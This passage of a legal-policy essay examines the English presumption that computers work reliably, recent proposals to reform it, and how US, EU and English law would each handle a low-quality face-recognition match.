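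The presumption concerns malfunction, so rebutting it does little to show that an input was outside the range the system was designed for. A face-recognition program can work as designed and still give an unreliable answer about a blurred photograph. Section 69 was arguably better suited to this problem because it also covered improper use. Searching with a picture below the developer's stated minimum quality could have counted as improper use, if someone had told the court about that minimum.

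### The 2025 call for evidence and what followed

In January 2025 the government asked for views on whether to keep the presumption. It proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as accounting records or the results of plagiarism detectors. The reform would not cover material that a device merely captures or records, such as photographs, text messages and breathalyser readouts.

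Breathalyser readouts belong in the first group because a machine like the Alcotest calculates its result instead of just recording it. If Parliament excluded such machines from reform, the presumption would still apply to a kind of device in which a programming error has already affected results.

Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, proposed three levels of scrutiny, the lightest for devices that follow fixed rules and the strictest for complex probabilistic AI. This is better than applying one test to everything, although a simple device can still have a serious bug. They consider both section 69 and the presumption outdated, and want developers and prosecutors to prove reliability.

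By September 2026 the Ministry of Justice was still promising to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". Members of the House of Lords had meanwhile tried to change the law themselves. In February, Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) shows, Baroness Chakrabarti and three colleagues proposed bringing back section 69. In March she offered a milder version, which would have abolished the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence if:

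- nobody challenged it
- the court thought that nobody could reasonably challenge it, or
- the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable

She withdrew the amendment after the minister promised to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, accepted this but told the House that it left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place.

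The draft rules that followed were narrower than the amendment. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that members approved changes to promote compliance with two existing sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, subject to adjustments and to ministers consulting the peers. One of those sections, section 129, applies when a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, and requires proof that the information was accurate. It could help if someone had put the wrong name on a custody photograph, but would do little about a blurred picture, which may be an accurate copy of what the camera recorded.

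The proposal concerned the part of the rules on hearsay. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June and mostly in force since 5 October, left that part unchanged.

### One blurred photograph under three systems

Suppose a shop camera films a thief whose eyes are 30 pixels apart in the image. The police use a face recognition program that its developer has tested only on faces with at least 64 pixels between the eyes. The program matches the thief to a man's custody photograph with a score of 0.92, and officers arrest the man the next day.

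| | US federal courts | EU, from December 2027 | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to know about the limit? | Whoever offers the match through an expert at trial | The developer, and police following its manual | A laboratory, if the code covers the work |
| Who has to report it? | That party, if the other side objects | The developer, in the manual | An expert, if the problem means the work broke the code |
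| Who enforces this? | The trial judge | A supervisory authority | The judge, and the Regulator where the code applies |

An American federal judge could exclude the match under Rule 702, but only after the man's arrest. If the man pleads guilty, or prosecutors use the match only to find other evidence, a judge may never consider the pixel count.

Under the EU's rules, officers would have no right to run the picture if the manual set a minimum of 64 pixels. If they ran it anyway, two people might have to confirm the match. Police also may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely on such a match, although a lineup built around the match might avoid that rule. A supervisory authority could investigate and fine the developer if the manual was inadequate. Each country decides to what extent the authority can fine its police.

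The AI Act does not make the match inadmissible or require anyone to tell the trial judge about the 30 pixels. National evidence law governs the trial, so a man could win his complaint to the authority and still have the match used against him in court.

In England, the man's protection would depend mostly on police guidance and on whoever compared the faces. If prosecutors offered the match at trial, the judge could exclude it as unfair, but would first have to learn of the problem. Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, said in March 2026 that the parties choose what to put forward and the court makes sure that only admissible evidence reaches the jury (Westminster Brief, *Automated Enforcement Technology*, 2026).

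The most effective remedy would be to make the program count the pixels in the face, which is easy. If there were too few, it would either refuse to search or print a warning that had to stay with the result. Neither the AI Act nor the English code expressly requires this. The next best remedy is a legal limit in a manual, but that relies on a busy officer to read the manual and measure the face.

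### Delay, cost and secrecy

The main British objection to abolishing the presumption is delay. Almost every criminal case now involves a computer record, and the ministry warned that having to prove every device reliable could slow cases down, according to Gazette.ie's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. The Rule Committee also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring such proof in every case.

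That is a good argument against bringing back section 69 unchanged, but a weaker one against Chakrabarti's second amendment, which did not apply to unchallenged evidence. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 100,000 prosecutions a year use computer records. If proving that the computer works takes half an hour in each case, the total is 50,000 hours. If the defence raises a reasonable challenge in only 2 per cent of cases and each challenge takes five hours, the total is 10,000 hours. Many tactical challenges would raise the second total, but judges could reject those that had no basis.

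Arbuthnot replied to the objection with examples from a letter the minister had sent him. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India requires strict authentication. He observed that criminal courts in these countries had not stopped functioning. These examples do not show how much time the rules take, but they do suggest that stricter rules are workable. In Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, Kidron uses the government's argument that computer evidence is everywhere against it, asking "how can we allow it to remain above the law?"

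Testing before use costs money even if nobody disputes a result. Validating STRmix at one American state laboratory took thousands of hours, and small laboratories may give up useful methods if they have to do the same. Sharing the developer's test data would reduce the cost, although each laboratory would still have to test the steps its own staff perform. Failing to test can also be expensive. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending its position on Horizon.

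Developers may also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, as the maker of COMPAS did. The AI Act lets authorities see technical documents, and in some circumstances source code, but requires them to keep the information confidential. This protects the developer but doesn't help a defendant who wants to challenge a result. Kidron asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system, and neither the AI Act nor the proposed British rules fully solves this problem.

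Secrecy is a better reason for withholding source code than for withholding a tool's limits. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors in Horizon, and sub-postmasters could have used it without seeing any of the code. The man in the blurred-photograph case would need the pixel count, the limit stated in the manual and the test results that support that limit. Publishing poor results might reduce the developer's sales, but a competitor could not learn from them how to build the program.
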